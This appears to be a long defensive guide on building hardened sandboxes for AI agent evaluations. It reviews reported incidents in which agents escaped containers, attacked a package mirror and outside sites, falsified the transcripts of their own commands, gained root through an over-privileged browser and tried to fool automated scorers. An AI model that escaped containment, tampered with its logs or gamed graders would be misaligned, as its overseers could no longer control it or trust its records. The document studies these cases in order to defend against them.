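The agents gained access by exploiting the kernel, so the installed programs were again only a means. Tools for building software may have made the exploit easier to prepare and run. OpenAI describes the kinds of tools in its containers but doesn't list them all, so outsiders can't tell which ones a smaller image would have lacked.

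### What METR found independently

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

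Agents could post on this board with only the permissions needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Even before agents began writing to each other, an agent could see from the mirror's stored files what others had fetched. This supports the view that the shared service mattered more than any program in the image.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

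The investigators also found that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands. These agents escaped their containers and replaced part of the system that runs tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The cases it found were small tests, but it may have missed subtler ones.

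Evaluators normally rely on transcripts to find out which programs an agent used. If an agent can alter the software that runs its commands, evaluators also need logs from somewhere the agent can't reach.

METR's findings have important limits. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigation therefore provides no independent check on OpenAI's account of the unpatched kernel. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and caught it making several errors.

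### A browser with root privileges

The closest match to the programs in GTFOBins comes from OpenAI's review of its training runs. An agent had to publish a post on a social media site running locally. The post had to show a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set it.

While looking for another way, the agent found that its browser had root privileges. It used the browser to change the rules for who may use `sudo`, which gave the agent root too. The agent could then interfere with the process that controlled the post's time. The training system rewarded the agent for completing the task.

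In this incident, the installed browser gave the agent access that its own account lacked, much as a text editor does when a `sudo` rule lets a user run it as root. OpenAI doesn't explain how the browser got root privileges, so it isn't clear whether the cause was a setuid bit, a `sudo` rule or a service that started the browser as root.

Removing the browser would have closed this route to root access, but the agent might have had no way to use the site. Running the browser under an ordinary account would have kept the task possible without the extra privileges. OpenAI reports that in this case the agent had root access only within the training environment, that it did not escape to the host, and that no data was sent out.

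### Did common utilities matter less?

These cases suggest that package installation and programs with too much privilege matter more than the presence of common utilities. The evidence partly supports this, since a well-equipped container isn't enough to cause an incident. AISI's agents all had internet access and were free to download tools, but they behaved as intended in 112 of 122 runs.

General-purpose computing was probably necessary for most of what these agents did, even though they could have replaced most individual utilities. An agent that could only edit text would have struggled to do the same things. However, none of these organisations reports running the same tasks without a shell or Python for comparison.

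Installing packages involves a program in the container, a server that supplies the packages and sometimes a login. In OpenAI's case, the server and the login caused the problem. An evaluator who includes every required package in the container image and blocks access to that server could leave the package manager installed at little risk, provided the agent can't run it with elevated privileges.

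There is less evidence on over-privileged programs, as it comes from one training example. But such cases may be much more common than the public record suggests, because an agent that becomes root inside its own container doesn't damage another company or set off a network alarm. OpenAI found the browser case only because it searched old training transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. It also reports that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs for its research model.

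Incident counts are a poor guide to how common each failure is. An open internet connection was involved most often, but Anthropic's four incidents all came from evaluations by one partner, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four independent ones. The companies also chose which records to search and what to publish.

The public incidents suggest that evaluators would have gained most by closing unneeded connections, protecting the services agents could reach, and removing extra privileges from programs. No public account identifies an ordinary, unprivileged utility whose removal would clearly have prevented the incident.

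| Case | What the agent had | What opened the route | Role of installed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 test, 2024 | Kali Linux with security tools | A Docker control interface left within reach | Means only |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A sandbox with access to a few services, and instructions to escape | An exploit with several steps | Unknown, because the system card's account names no programs |
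| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Hacking challenges with an internet connection that the prompt denied | A misconfiguration that left the internet open | Apparently means only, though the July report lists no programs |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | A virtual machine with internet access, running Kali Linux according to NeuralTrust | Internet access that AISI allowed on purpose | Means only, with Tor the hardest to replace |
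| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and package installation | Flaws in the shared package mirror, which had its own internet connection | Means only, while the package service supplied the access |
| OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July 2026 | Access to the mirror and root on its host after the exploit | A published kernel flaw on the mirror's machine | Means only, though OpenAI gives no full inventory |
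| OpenAI's training example | A browser for using a local website | A browser that ran with root privileges | The browser supplied the access |

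## What removing programs achieves and what it costs

No one can tell from the public accounts what the agents would have done in an image with fewer programs. That depends on how many of the missing programs an agent can replace by writing its own code. Removing programs may also make the test result harder to interpret.

### What an agent can replace

`curl` fetches a file by opening a network connection through the kernel, sending a request in a standard format and saving the reply. A short Python script can do the same, and Python's standard library can also unpack archives, search text and list files. An agent that has Python but no `curl`, `tar` or `grep` loses only a little time. If it has a compiler instead of an interpreter, it can write the missing utility in C and build it. Programs the agent writes run with only its own permissions, so they can't replace `sudo` or provide a network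 connection where there is none.

Models already make similar substitutions in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install the usual Python data-science packages, while others write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library. When memory was tight, the container ran out of it during the installation, so only the second approach could work. This shows that some models can do without software that others install first, although it didn't test removal, since the packages were available.

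Larger programs are harder to replace. An agent can write a download client in a few lines, but a browser or a compiler would take far more work. Removing one of these may delay the agent considerably, and the delay is more useful if somebody is monitoring the run. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning behaviour. If replacing a missing program takes an hour, staff might stop the run before the agent finishes. Without monitoring, an agent with a large budget can spend the hour building the replacement.

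Removing a program can also let the evaluator remove a privilege. According to *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), many penetration-testing programs need root and extra Linux capabilities in the container, and each added capability weakens the container's isolation from the host. If the task doesn't need such a program, the evaluator can remove both the program and the extra capabilities. Even if the agent then writes its own version of the program, it can't give itself those capabilities.

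### Why permission by name is weak

Some people prefer to leave the programs in the image and restrict which ones the agent may run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules that determine whether it allows a particular tool, or a command within a tool, asks the user first, or refuses. In an example from lecture slides at UT Austin, the agent may check the state of a Git repository freely, must ask before uploading changes, and may not use `sudo`.

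Claude Code checks these rules before a command starts. Suppose an evaluator permits the program that runs a project's tests. That program executes whatever code the test files contain, and a coding agent often writes those files itself. The test runner starts because its name is on the list. Anything the tests then do, including starting a program that isn't on the list, happens after the check. According to the slides from UT Austin, the rules don't constrain a subprocess once it is running.

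The same problem affects interpreters, build tools, and package managers that run installation scripts. A list of forbidden programs is even weaker, because it would have to name every program that could do the forbidden job, including those the agent hasn't written yet. For example, a rule against `curl` doesn't block a Python script that fetches the same page.

System administrators have long had this problem with `sudo`. Red Hat's *How to configure /etc/sudoers to prevent shell escaping?* discusses one response, the "noexec" tag, which is meant to stop a permitted program from launching others. But a text editor running as root can still overwrite a protected file without launching another program.

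Another response is to also check the commands that a permitted program starts. Sudo (2021) added an option in version 1.9.8 that lets an administrator's rules cover these commands. With the option on, `vipw`, which opens the system's account file in an editor, stopped working even without further restrictions, although the similar program `visudo` still worked. An evaluator who tried something like this in a container might also break programs that the task needs, and would have to test each one.

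A boundary enforced by the operating system doesn't depend on program names. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the kernel applies the sandbox's file restrictions to shell commands and all their child processes, whatever the commands do. But the sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file reader, so users need permission rules for that. Evaluation sandboxes likewise don't cover tools that run in the harness.

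Lists of names are also useful when none of the permitted tools can run code. If the harness only lets an agent read certain files and submit an answer, the agent cannot start another program. But few coding or hacking tasks can be done with only those two tools.

### What happens to the score

An agent may fail a task because a program is missing, and the evaluator may then conclude that the model lacks the skill. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this could lead a developer to release a model with safeguards that are too weak.

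The UK AI Security Institute considers it hard to predict which tools a model will need, so an evaluator can't reliably prevent failures caused by missing tools by listing the necessary ones beforehand. The institute built its own sandboxing toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some, for example, could run Python securely but didn't give the agent access to the internet or the file system.

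Hacking exercises commonly include realistic details so that evaluators can accurately assess what a model could do in real settings. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risks. The same trade-off applies to installed programs. Removing them could understate the danger, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a company won't remove its tools first. But if an evaluator wants to know what an agent could do after breaking into a stripped-down production server, testing it in a container full of developer tools would overstate the danger.

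Nobody seems to have measured how much a smaller container image lowers scores, but Anthropic has measured the effect of limiting containers' computing resources. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The strictest setting enforced each task's recommended amounts exactly, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

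Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, as the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level reduced crashes but did not clearly improve scores, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, scores rose faster than crashes fell, because agents could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In a similar experiment on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect of extra resources evidently depends on the tasks, and the effect of removing programs probably does too.

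The maintainers of Terminal-Bench treat a change to the agent's tools as a new version of the benchmark. Under their numbering system, such a change requires everyone to rerun the trials, while a correction to the scoring only requires regrading the old ones. An evaluator who removes programs from an image should likewise avoid comparing the new scores with old ones from the full image.

Studies of blocked tools suggest that removing programs could make agents worse at their tasks. The tools in these studies are functions that a harness offers to the model, so the results may not carry over to programs in a container. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, all four models tested did worse as more tools were blocked. Tools that failed without an error message were especially disruptive, and agents were more likely to carry the values those tools returned into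 later steps.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 1,920 trials, in which agents noticed faults mainly when they received an error. How an evaluator removes a capability may therefore matter. If a program is missing, the shell normally returns an error saying it can't find the command. A blocked network connection may hang without an error, and the agent can waste many steps before working out why.

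Models also respond differently to the same obstacle. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) broke one tool and offered a substitute. Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model switched to the substitute in more than 77% of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45%. GPT-4o often used a different tool to do something else, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often retried the broken one. Removing a program could therefore change how models rank as well as lower their scores.

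Some models conceal that a tool is missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and invented both quantities of emergency supplies and a submission number. On the same problem, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the missing tool and gave the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. A scorer that only records whether the task was completed would give the honest answers no credit, and might accept the invented one if it didn't check the environment.

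### Missing tools and probing

Removing tools may also make an agent behave less safely. The main evidence is OpenAI's finding that its models probed their training environments especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Training rewarded some of this probing, which could make the models more likely to probe later.

OpenAI also reports which ExploitGym tasks its agents discussed on their message board. The agents were working on this evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was thus more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

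This suggests that agents look for other routes when they can't make progress, but it doesn't show that removing programs causes probing. ExploitGym asks an agent to exploit a particular vulnerability, and some can't be exploited in the way the task requires. METR cites the benchmark creators' estimate that this is true of roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs. Additional utilities wouldn't have made those tasks possible, and OpenAI doesn't report that the unsolved tasks came with fewer programs than the rest.

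Run length may explain part of the pattern. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks, and that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. The subject of the tasks probably mattered too. According to METR, agents that had to exploit existing software often thought of downloading other versions of it, which led them to the package repository where the message board was. An agent that is fixing a web page and lacks an archiver has less reason to go there.

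METR's transcripts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. There was no comparison group of agents that had done neither. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the board. If the tasks were spread evenly, thousands of agents must have had an unsolved task without using the board, so an impossible task wasn't enough on its own to make an agent use it.

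The finding from training is more relevant because it directly concerns missing tools. But OpenAI gives no rates for runs with and without the expected tools. It also mentions unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations in the same training runs, either of which could have made a task unsolvable. The finding is also about tools that agents expected to have. An agent told that it has a working browser may respond to its absence differently from one told from the start that it has none.

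Instructions may have a larger effect than removing programs from the image. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt instead of the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

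### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to vary the installed programs while keeping the isolation the same. SandboxEscapeBench gave the agents the same standard utilities in every task, and the studies of trimmed images tested whether applications still worked and did not involve an agent. Anthropic's resource experiment varied only computing resources and kept everything else fixed, and the same design would work for installed programs.

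An evaluator could adapt that structure by preparing three images:

| Image | Programs available to the agent | What a comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Shell, Python, compiler, and the usual download, archive and debugging programs | The baseline |
| Reduced | Shell and Python, without the other utilities | Whether small utilities matter to an agent that can write replacements |
| Restricted | Shell and the few programs the harness needs, without Python or a compiler | Whether general-purpose programming matters |

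All three images would need the same kernel, user account, capabilities, network rules, model, harness and token budget. None should contain a setuid program, because the comparison would then mix the effect of a program with that of a privilege. None should offer a package mirror either, because the agent could use it to reinstall what the evaluator had removed. A fourth image could add a single over-privileged program to the reduced set. If agents escaped or gained root access more often with that one program than with all the ordinary utilities, this would be strong evidence that evaluators should look for privileges first.

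The evaluator would give the agents two kinds of task. In the first, the evaluator would plant weaknesses and tell the agent to escape, as Marchand and colleagues did, to measure its ability to do so. The second would be ordinary coding tasks that don't mention escape, to measure lost performance and unprompted probing. Some of these coding tasks should be solvable in every image, which the evaluator can confirm by running a known solution in each, and others should be impossible in all of them. The evaluator could then see whether agents probe because a program is missing or because they can't finish the task.

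Half the runs should begin with an accurate list of the available programs, and the other half should give the agent no list. This would test whether agents behave better when they know from the start that programs are missing than when they discover it partway through.

The evaluator would also need a definition of probing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) offers a starting point. It uses a model to check the log of a coding agent's run for changes to the environment that the task neither required nor authorised, such as altering system settings or the test software. These changes include installing packages without permission, which would bias this experiment because agents with fewer programs have more reason to install some. The evaluator should therefore count attempts to replace a missing program separately from attempts to reach other systems. An agent can also probe without changing anything,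 for example by scanning a network. The logs should come from somewhere the agent can't reach.

Comparing two images would require many runs of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that across 60,000 runs of software-repair tasks, a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. A difference of a few points between two images could easily be chance.

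If agents succeed in about half of their attempts, an evaluator needs roughly 3.9 / *d*² attempts with each image, where *d* is the difference in success rates, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of six percentage points requires about 1,100 attempts with each image, and three points about 4,400. SandboxEscapeBench's standard 90 attempts per model would reliably reveal only differences of about 21 points or more. Unprompted probing may be much rarer than success. If it rose from 1% of runs to 2%, the evaluator would need about 2,300 runs with each image to detect the change. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which repeated attempts at the same task aren't, so the evaluator should also use a wide range of tasks.

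If agents escaped equally often with the full and reduced images, removing small utilities would seem to do little for containment. A large drop in escapes with the restricted image alone would show that programming ability matters, and the evaluator would have to weigh that benefit against the number of ordinary tasks the agents could no longer do. If agents probed more on solvable tasks only when they hadn't been told which programs were missing, an accurate prompt might be enough to prevent the increase. If they probed more even after being told, removing programs would itself create a safety risk.

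## What a minimal, hardened evaluation environment contains

Evaluators have to choose images before anyone runs that experiment. The incidents and benchmarks provide enough evidence to make some of these choices, and ordinary security practice is a reasonable default for the rest.

### Three axes and the risk of the task

The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxing protocol groups choices about the evaluation environment into three axes, which are tooling, host and network. The tooling axis includes whether the model can execute code at all.

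An evaluator can set restrictions on tooling, the host and the network separately. A coding task needs loose restrictions on tooling but can have tight ones on the host and the network. A hacking exercise may need loose restrictions on tooling and some network access, so the host boundary has to be stronger.

If the agent keeps a shell and Python, removing other programs from the image makes little difference on the tooling axis. Most of the protection for a coding task therefore has to come from the other two axes.

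Under the protocol, a senior person responsible for the evaluation and a technical lead decide the level of isolation case by case. The more capable the model and the higher the stakes, the more secure the sandbox should be. AISI's toolkit supports Docker Compose for getting started, Kubernetes for more complex environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. In its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure behind its evaluations, AISI again describes isolation as "matching containment to the risk of the work".

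The model's skill at escaping should count in that decision even if the task looks harmless. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked a package mirror was only trying to complete a spreadsheet.

### An offline Python task

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an agent can fix a bug in a Python library that parses dates. The agent gets the source code and some of the tests, and the evaluator scores the fix with hidden tests. The library depends on two other packages, one of them partly written in C. The task doesn't require network access.

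*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI ran unit tests on model-written programs inside gVisor, with firewall rules that blocked every connection except those needed to control the experiment. An agent needs at least as much isolation, because it can read the result of each command and try something else.

The evaluator uses Inspect's default image, `python:3.12-bookworm`, only for the build stage, where the compiler builds the C code and the installer adds both packages at fixed versions. The final image starts from the slim variant of the same Python release, and the evaluator copies the installed packages and the library's source into it.

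Even if the base image is pinned, a later rebuild could change the environment by installing a newer version of another package. The evaluator should build the image once, record its digest, and use that image for every run. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect has an option for prebuilt images that skips building and stops the run before the first sample if an image is missing.

The evaluator can then go through the programs by family:

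| Family | Decision | Reason | Control to strengthen if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and Python | Keep | The agent has to run and test code | Host isolation and network rules, since the agent can write most missing utilities |
| `tar` and `timeout` | Keep | Inspect uses them to read files | File permissions, with no extra privilege for either program |
| File and text utilities | Keep | They save the agent time, and Python can replace them | File permissions |
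| Git | Keep | The agent can review its own changes | Remove saved logins and any later commits that contain the fix |
| `pip` | Keep | Some projects' tests call it | No route to a registry or mirror |
| `apt` | Remove | The agent needs no system packages during the run | No root access and no mirror |
| Compilers and build tools | Remove after the build | The C code is already compiled | A separate, patched kernel, because a compiler can speed up work on an exploit |
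| Download and remote-login clients | Remove | The agent has nothing to contact | Network rules enforced outside the container |
| System debuggers | Remove | Python's own debugger is enough | Separate accounts for any process that holds secrets |
| Setuid programs | Remove, or clear the setuid mark | The task needs none | A rule that processes can't gain privileges |

Before removing `apt`, the evaluator should save a list of the installed packages, because vulnerability scanners often rely on the package manager's records. The evaluator should also run a known solution in the final image to confirm that the task can still be solved.

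Removing the unprivileged programs is mostly good housekeeping, since the agent can recreate any small utility it wants.

A list of forbidden commands would add little protection. Rashidi's survey describes ShellSieve, a system that uses a language model to look for ways around such lists and tests each one in a sandbox. In a test on 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

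### Accounts and privileges

The standard Python image runs as root, so the evaluator should add an ordinary account and make it the container's default. The evaluator should also check for setuid programs, even if `sudo` is missing, because Debian normally includes others such as `su`, `passwd` and `mount`. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox for agents has no `sudo` and no accessible setuid programs.

The evaluator should also stop processes from gaining privileges after they start, in case the search for setuid programs missed one. Finally, the container should drop every Linux capability. METR restores six capabilities to root at the strict level of its harness, including those for switching users and changing who owns a file, but an agent working on this task from an ordinary account needs none of them.

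Using an ordinary account has a minor drawback. Inspect normally installs some of its tools as root so that the agent can't read them, but if the container can't run anything as root, Inspect installs them under the agent's account. METR says this matters only if the evaluation depends on the agent being unable to examine its own tools.

### Host directories and Inspect's check

The date-parsing task doesn't need any shared host directories, because the source code is in the image and Inspect can copy in other files. Sharing is most dangerous when a container can write to host files. Inspect has refused by default to start Docker containers with that access since version 0.3.280, released on 14 October 2026, according to AISI's *Changelog* (2026).

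An evaluator who has to share a directory with the container can make it read-only. Inspect then requires recent enough versions of Docker, Docker Compose and the Linux kernel, and checks that anything mounted inside the directory will also be read-only. It rejects the setup if the container has other privileges that could make the directory writable. The agent can still read everything in the directory, so the directory shouldn't contain keys or hidden tests.

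The UK AI Security Institute warns that the check covers only mounts, so the evaluator has to look separately for privileged mode, host devices and Docker's control socket. Making the socket read-only doesn't help, because a program can still send commands through it.

An evaluator can also turn the protection off by accident. Inspect requires the override even for some storage that isn't a host directory, such as a volume with a custom name. But the override applies to every container in the configuration file and also disables the checks on read-only directories, so an evaluator who adds it for a harmless volume removes the protection from the other containers too.

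### Credentials and identifying details

The container doesn't need a model provider's key, and it shouldn't inherit the host's environment variables, which often contain keys and internal addresses.

Less obvious details can also reveal a lot. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, its only network connection was through internal proxies to language models. It learned AISI's name from domain names and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research.

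The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. The agent would have fewer sources of information in the date-parsing container because that container has no proxy to query. The evaluator should still use neutral names for accounts and machines. Neutral names won't hide the fact that the agent is in a test, and AISI notes that an unusually empty environment may itself reveal this.

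### Writable space, network and virtual machine

The agent needs to write to its working directory and a temporary directory. Without writable temporary space, even installing a Python package fails. The evaluator can make the rest of the filesystem read-only and limit memory, processor time, the number of processes and the size of both directories. METR leaves the read-only setting off by default because most tasks aren't built for it. The limits should be somewhat higher than what the known solution uses, or the agent may fail for lack of resources.

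The container has no network at all, a setting that any custom Docker Compose file has to repeat.

Finally, the evaluator puts the container and the Docker service that manages it in a microVM, and keeps the harness outside. If a mistake exposes Docker's control socket, the agent can control only the Docker service in its own virtual machine. Both Docker and the University of Cambridge describe this arrangement for coding agents. Docker also lets users share their working files directly with the virtual machine, but warns that this leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files. An evaluator should choose the version without a shared workspace.

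The evaluator should test the task in the microVM as well, because some software behaves differently there. METR measured about 35 program starts per second on half a processor in one of Hawk's Kata configurations, which records every start, compared with about 410 in a configuration that doesn't wait for the recording. At those rates, a test suite that starts 10,000 programs one after another would take nearly five minutes instead of 24 seconds, so an agent could run out of time for reasons unrelated to its skill.

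### How well the evidence supports each setting

| Setting | Basis | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No internet or reachable package mirror | Incidents | Anthropic's open connection and OpenAI's package mirror |
| No Docker control socket | Incident and measurement | OpenAI's o1 test, and frequent escapes in SandboxEscapeBench |
| No privileged mode or writable host directories | Measurement | Frequent escapes in SandboxEscapeBench |
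| No credentials or identifying details | Incident and measurement | OpenAI's shared package login, and AISI's OpenClaw experiment |
| No programs with extra privilege | One incident and general practice | The browser with root access in OpenAI's training environment |
| A virtual machine outside | Indirect measurement and general practice | Agents exploited planted kernel flaws, but no test compared the same tasks in microVMs |
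| Dependencies installed in advance and a pinned image | General practice | These keep the environment the same between runs |
| Limited writable space and processes | General practice | No public incident shows that these limits would have contained an agent |
| No unneeded unprivileged utilities | General practice | No experiment has isolated the effect on agents |

An evaluator with little time should start at the top of this table. The bottom row is also most likely to interfere with the agent's work.

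### Tasks that need packages or attack tools

| Control | Offline Python task | Task that needs packages during the run | Cybersecurity task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Shell, Python, Git and small utilities | Also a package installer, and a compiler if packages need one | Also scanners, debuggers, compilers and specialised tools |
| Network | None | One package mirror | A private network that contains only the targets |
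| Supporting services | None | A preloaded mirror for each run, without internet access | Only services on the private network |
| Account | Ordinary user | Ordinary user who installs packages in a personal directory | Root only if a tool requires it |
| Capabilities | None | None | Only those that a required tool uses |
| Credentials | None | If the mirror needs a login, one that works for a single run | Planted ones that work nowhere else |
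| Writable space | Small | Enough for the packages | Enough for the tools' output |
| Outer boundary | A microVM | Separate microVMs for the agent and the mirror | A separate virtual machine or group of machines for each run |
| Supervision | Log review after the run | Alerts on unusual requests to the mirror | Live monitoring by someone who can stop the run |

To secure package installation, the evaluator mainly has to harden the package mirror, which should also refuse requests without a login. If the agent needs a package that isn't on the mirror, the evaluator can add it and start a new run.

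In a cybersecurity task, each kind of tool calls for a different control. If the agent has a scanner, it matters more that the private network has no exit, because the scanner can find machines the evaluator forgot about. Debuggers are safer if they can't attach to processes the agent didn't start, as in METR's Nitro microVMs. Tools that need root or extra capabilities weaken the container's restrictions, so the virtual machine around the container matters more.

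The targets need hardening too, apart from the weakness that the agent is supposed to exploit. An agent that takes over a server gains whatever access that server has, so a target with access to a host directory or the internet would undo the restrictions on the agent's own container. Evaluators should also give targets domain names reserved for testing, which nobody can register. Claude once attacked a real company because the company had the same name as a fictional target.

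Tasks that need a graphics processor are harder to protect because METR's harness can't run them on its hardened runtimes. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR advises evaluators either to remove internet access, monitor more closely and require human approval, or to use dedicated infrastructure.

### Checking the running container

A configuration file shows what the evaluator intended, but the running container may differ. AI Engineer, a site for AI developers, recommends supporting each claim about a sandbox with evidence, such as the image's identity, the directories actually mounted and a failed attempt to connect to the internet.

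The evaluator can list the packages in the finished image, then search all its files for setuid bits and file capabilities, because a package list would miss programs copied in by hand. Repeating the search after the harness starts is worthwhile because Inspect adds its own files to the running container.

Next, the evaluator tries each forbidden route from the agent's account. Attempts to contact an outside address, look up a domain name, reach the cloud metadata service, use a control socket or write to a protected directory should all fail. Each attempt should succeed in a disposable container where the evaluator has opened that route. If it doesn't, the earlier failure may only show that the test doesn't work.

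Escape attempts should also trigger monitoring. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for secure AI, reports that during the escape test of Claude Mythos Preview, the researcher learned of the escape from the model's email, not from an alert.

Some controls fail without raising an error, as NVIDIA's file restrictions do on a kernel without Landlock. NVIDIA therefore provides a script that tests them in a running sandbox.

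A safe container can also look unsafe. In gVisor, a program may appear able to write to a sensitive kernel setting, but the change affects only gVisor's imitation kernel, not the host. METR therefore tells evaluators to judge an escape test by whether the agent reached the host, not by which interfaces it could see.

### SandboxEval

Evaluators can take some of these checks from *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025), which contains 51 tests for systems that run untrusted code. The tests are Python scripts that don't need a language model, so an evaluator can run them after every change to the environment.

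Nineteen tests check what the code can learn about the system, its directories and its files. Seventeen check whether it can read, change or take control of files. Eight check whether it can communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as gaining root access, filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI, runs untrusted code in gVisor under an ordinary account and blocks almost all network traffic. In the tests, it denied every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation. The code could write only to the temporary directory and `/proc`, which mainly holds information about the code's own processes. When the tests ran on a laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, and so did the forced shutdown.

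The tests also found that the environment variables in Dyff's container included keys, IP addresses and hashes, which led the researchers to review whether the container needed them. Dyff was a well-protected platform, so evaluators with simpler setups should expect to find similar variables in their own containers.

Some results are indirect because Rabin and colleagues, to avoid causing damage, often checked whether the code had permission to do something without doing it. The tests also don't search for unknown flaws in the kernel or in gVisor. A good result shows that the configuration blocks a set of common actions, but a capable agent may try others.

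### SandboxBench

SandboxBench uses an agent to test the environment. Seven of its eight escape challenges contain a deliberate misconfiguration, and the eighth uses a default container. The other challenges cover exfiltration and planted credentials.

Inspect Evals reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges when it had root access, preinstalled tools and hints, but it didn't escape from the default container. On the seven misconfigured containers, the small model GPT-4o-mini matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with five escapes. Each of GPT-4o-mini's escapes took less than two minutes. These models are old, so evaluators should test with a current one before relying on a result.

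All three models failed one challenge because the container lacked files needed to compile code for the kernel. This is some evidence that missing software can stop an agent, but a more capable model might have succeeded without those files. The container also had a dangerous capability that the evaluator should have removed anyway.

Evaluators can replace the benchmark's container with their own configuration. Every escape challenge should then end with the agent contained, but three features of the benchmark could mislead them:

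- An escape counts only if the agent writes a particular file on the host. An agent that merely reads the host's files gets the same result as one that never left the container.
- A challenge may not work as intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to get credentials from a cloud metadata service because the test environment didn't have one.
- The documentation's example of a hardened container turns off Docker's default filter on system calls. An evaluator who copies it should turn the filter back on.

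Some of the challenges deliberately expose Docker's control socket, so the whole benchmark belongs on a disposable virtual machine.

### Repeating the checks

Evaluators should repeat the checks whenever they update the image, the kernel, Docker, the network rules or the harness. Inspect changed in several relevant ways within two weeks in October 2026. The day after the block on writable host directories, AISI released a version that stopped Inspect from unpacking archives on the host when it read files from a Docker container. The agent could control the contents of those archives and might have used them to fill the host's disk.

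On 28 October, another release fixed a flaw that let agents' commands bypass transcript recording. It also made Inspect read files with the permissions of the container's default account instead of using Docker's more privileged copying function, so file reads now require a shell, `tar` and `timeout`. An evaluator who had removed one of these programs in September would have found in November that Inspect could no longer collect the agent's answer.
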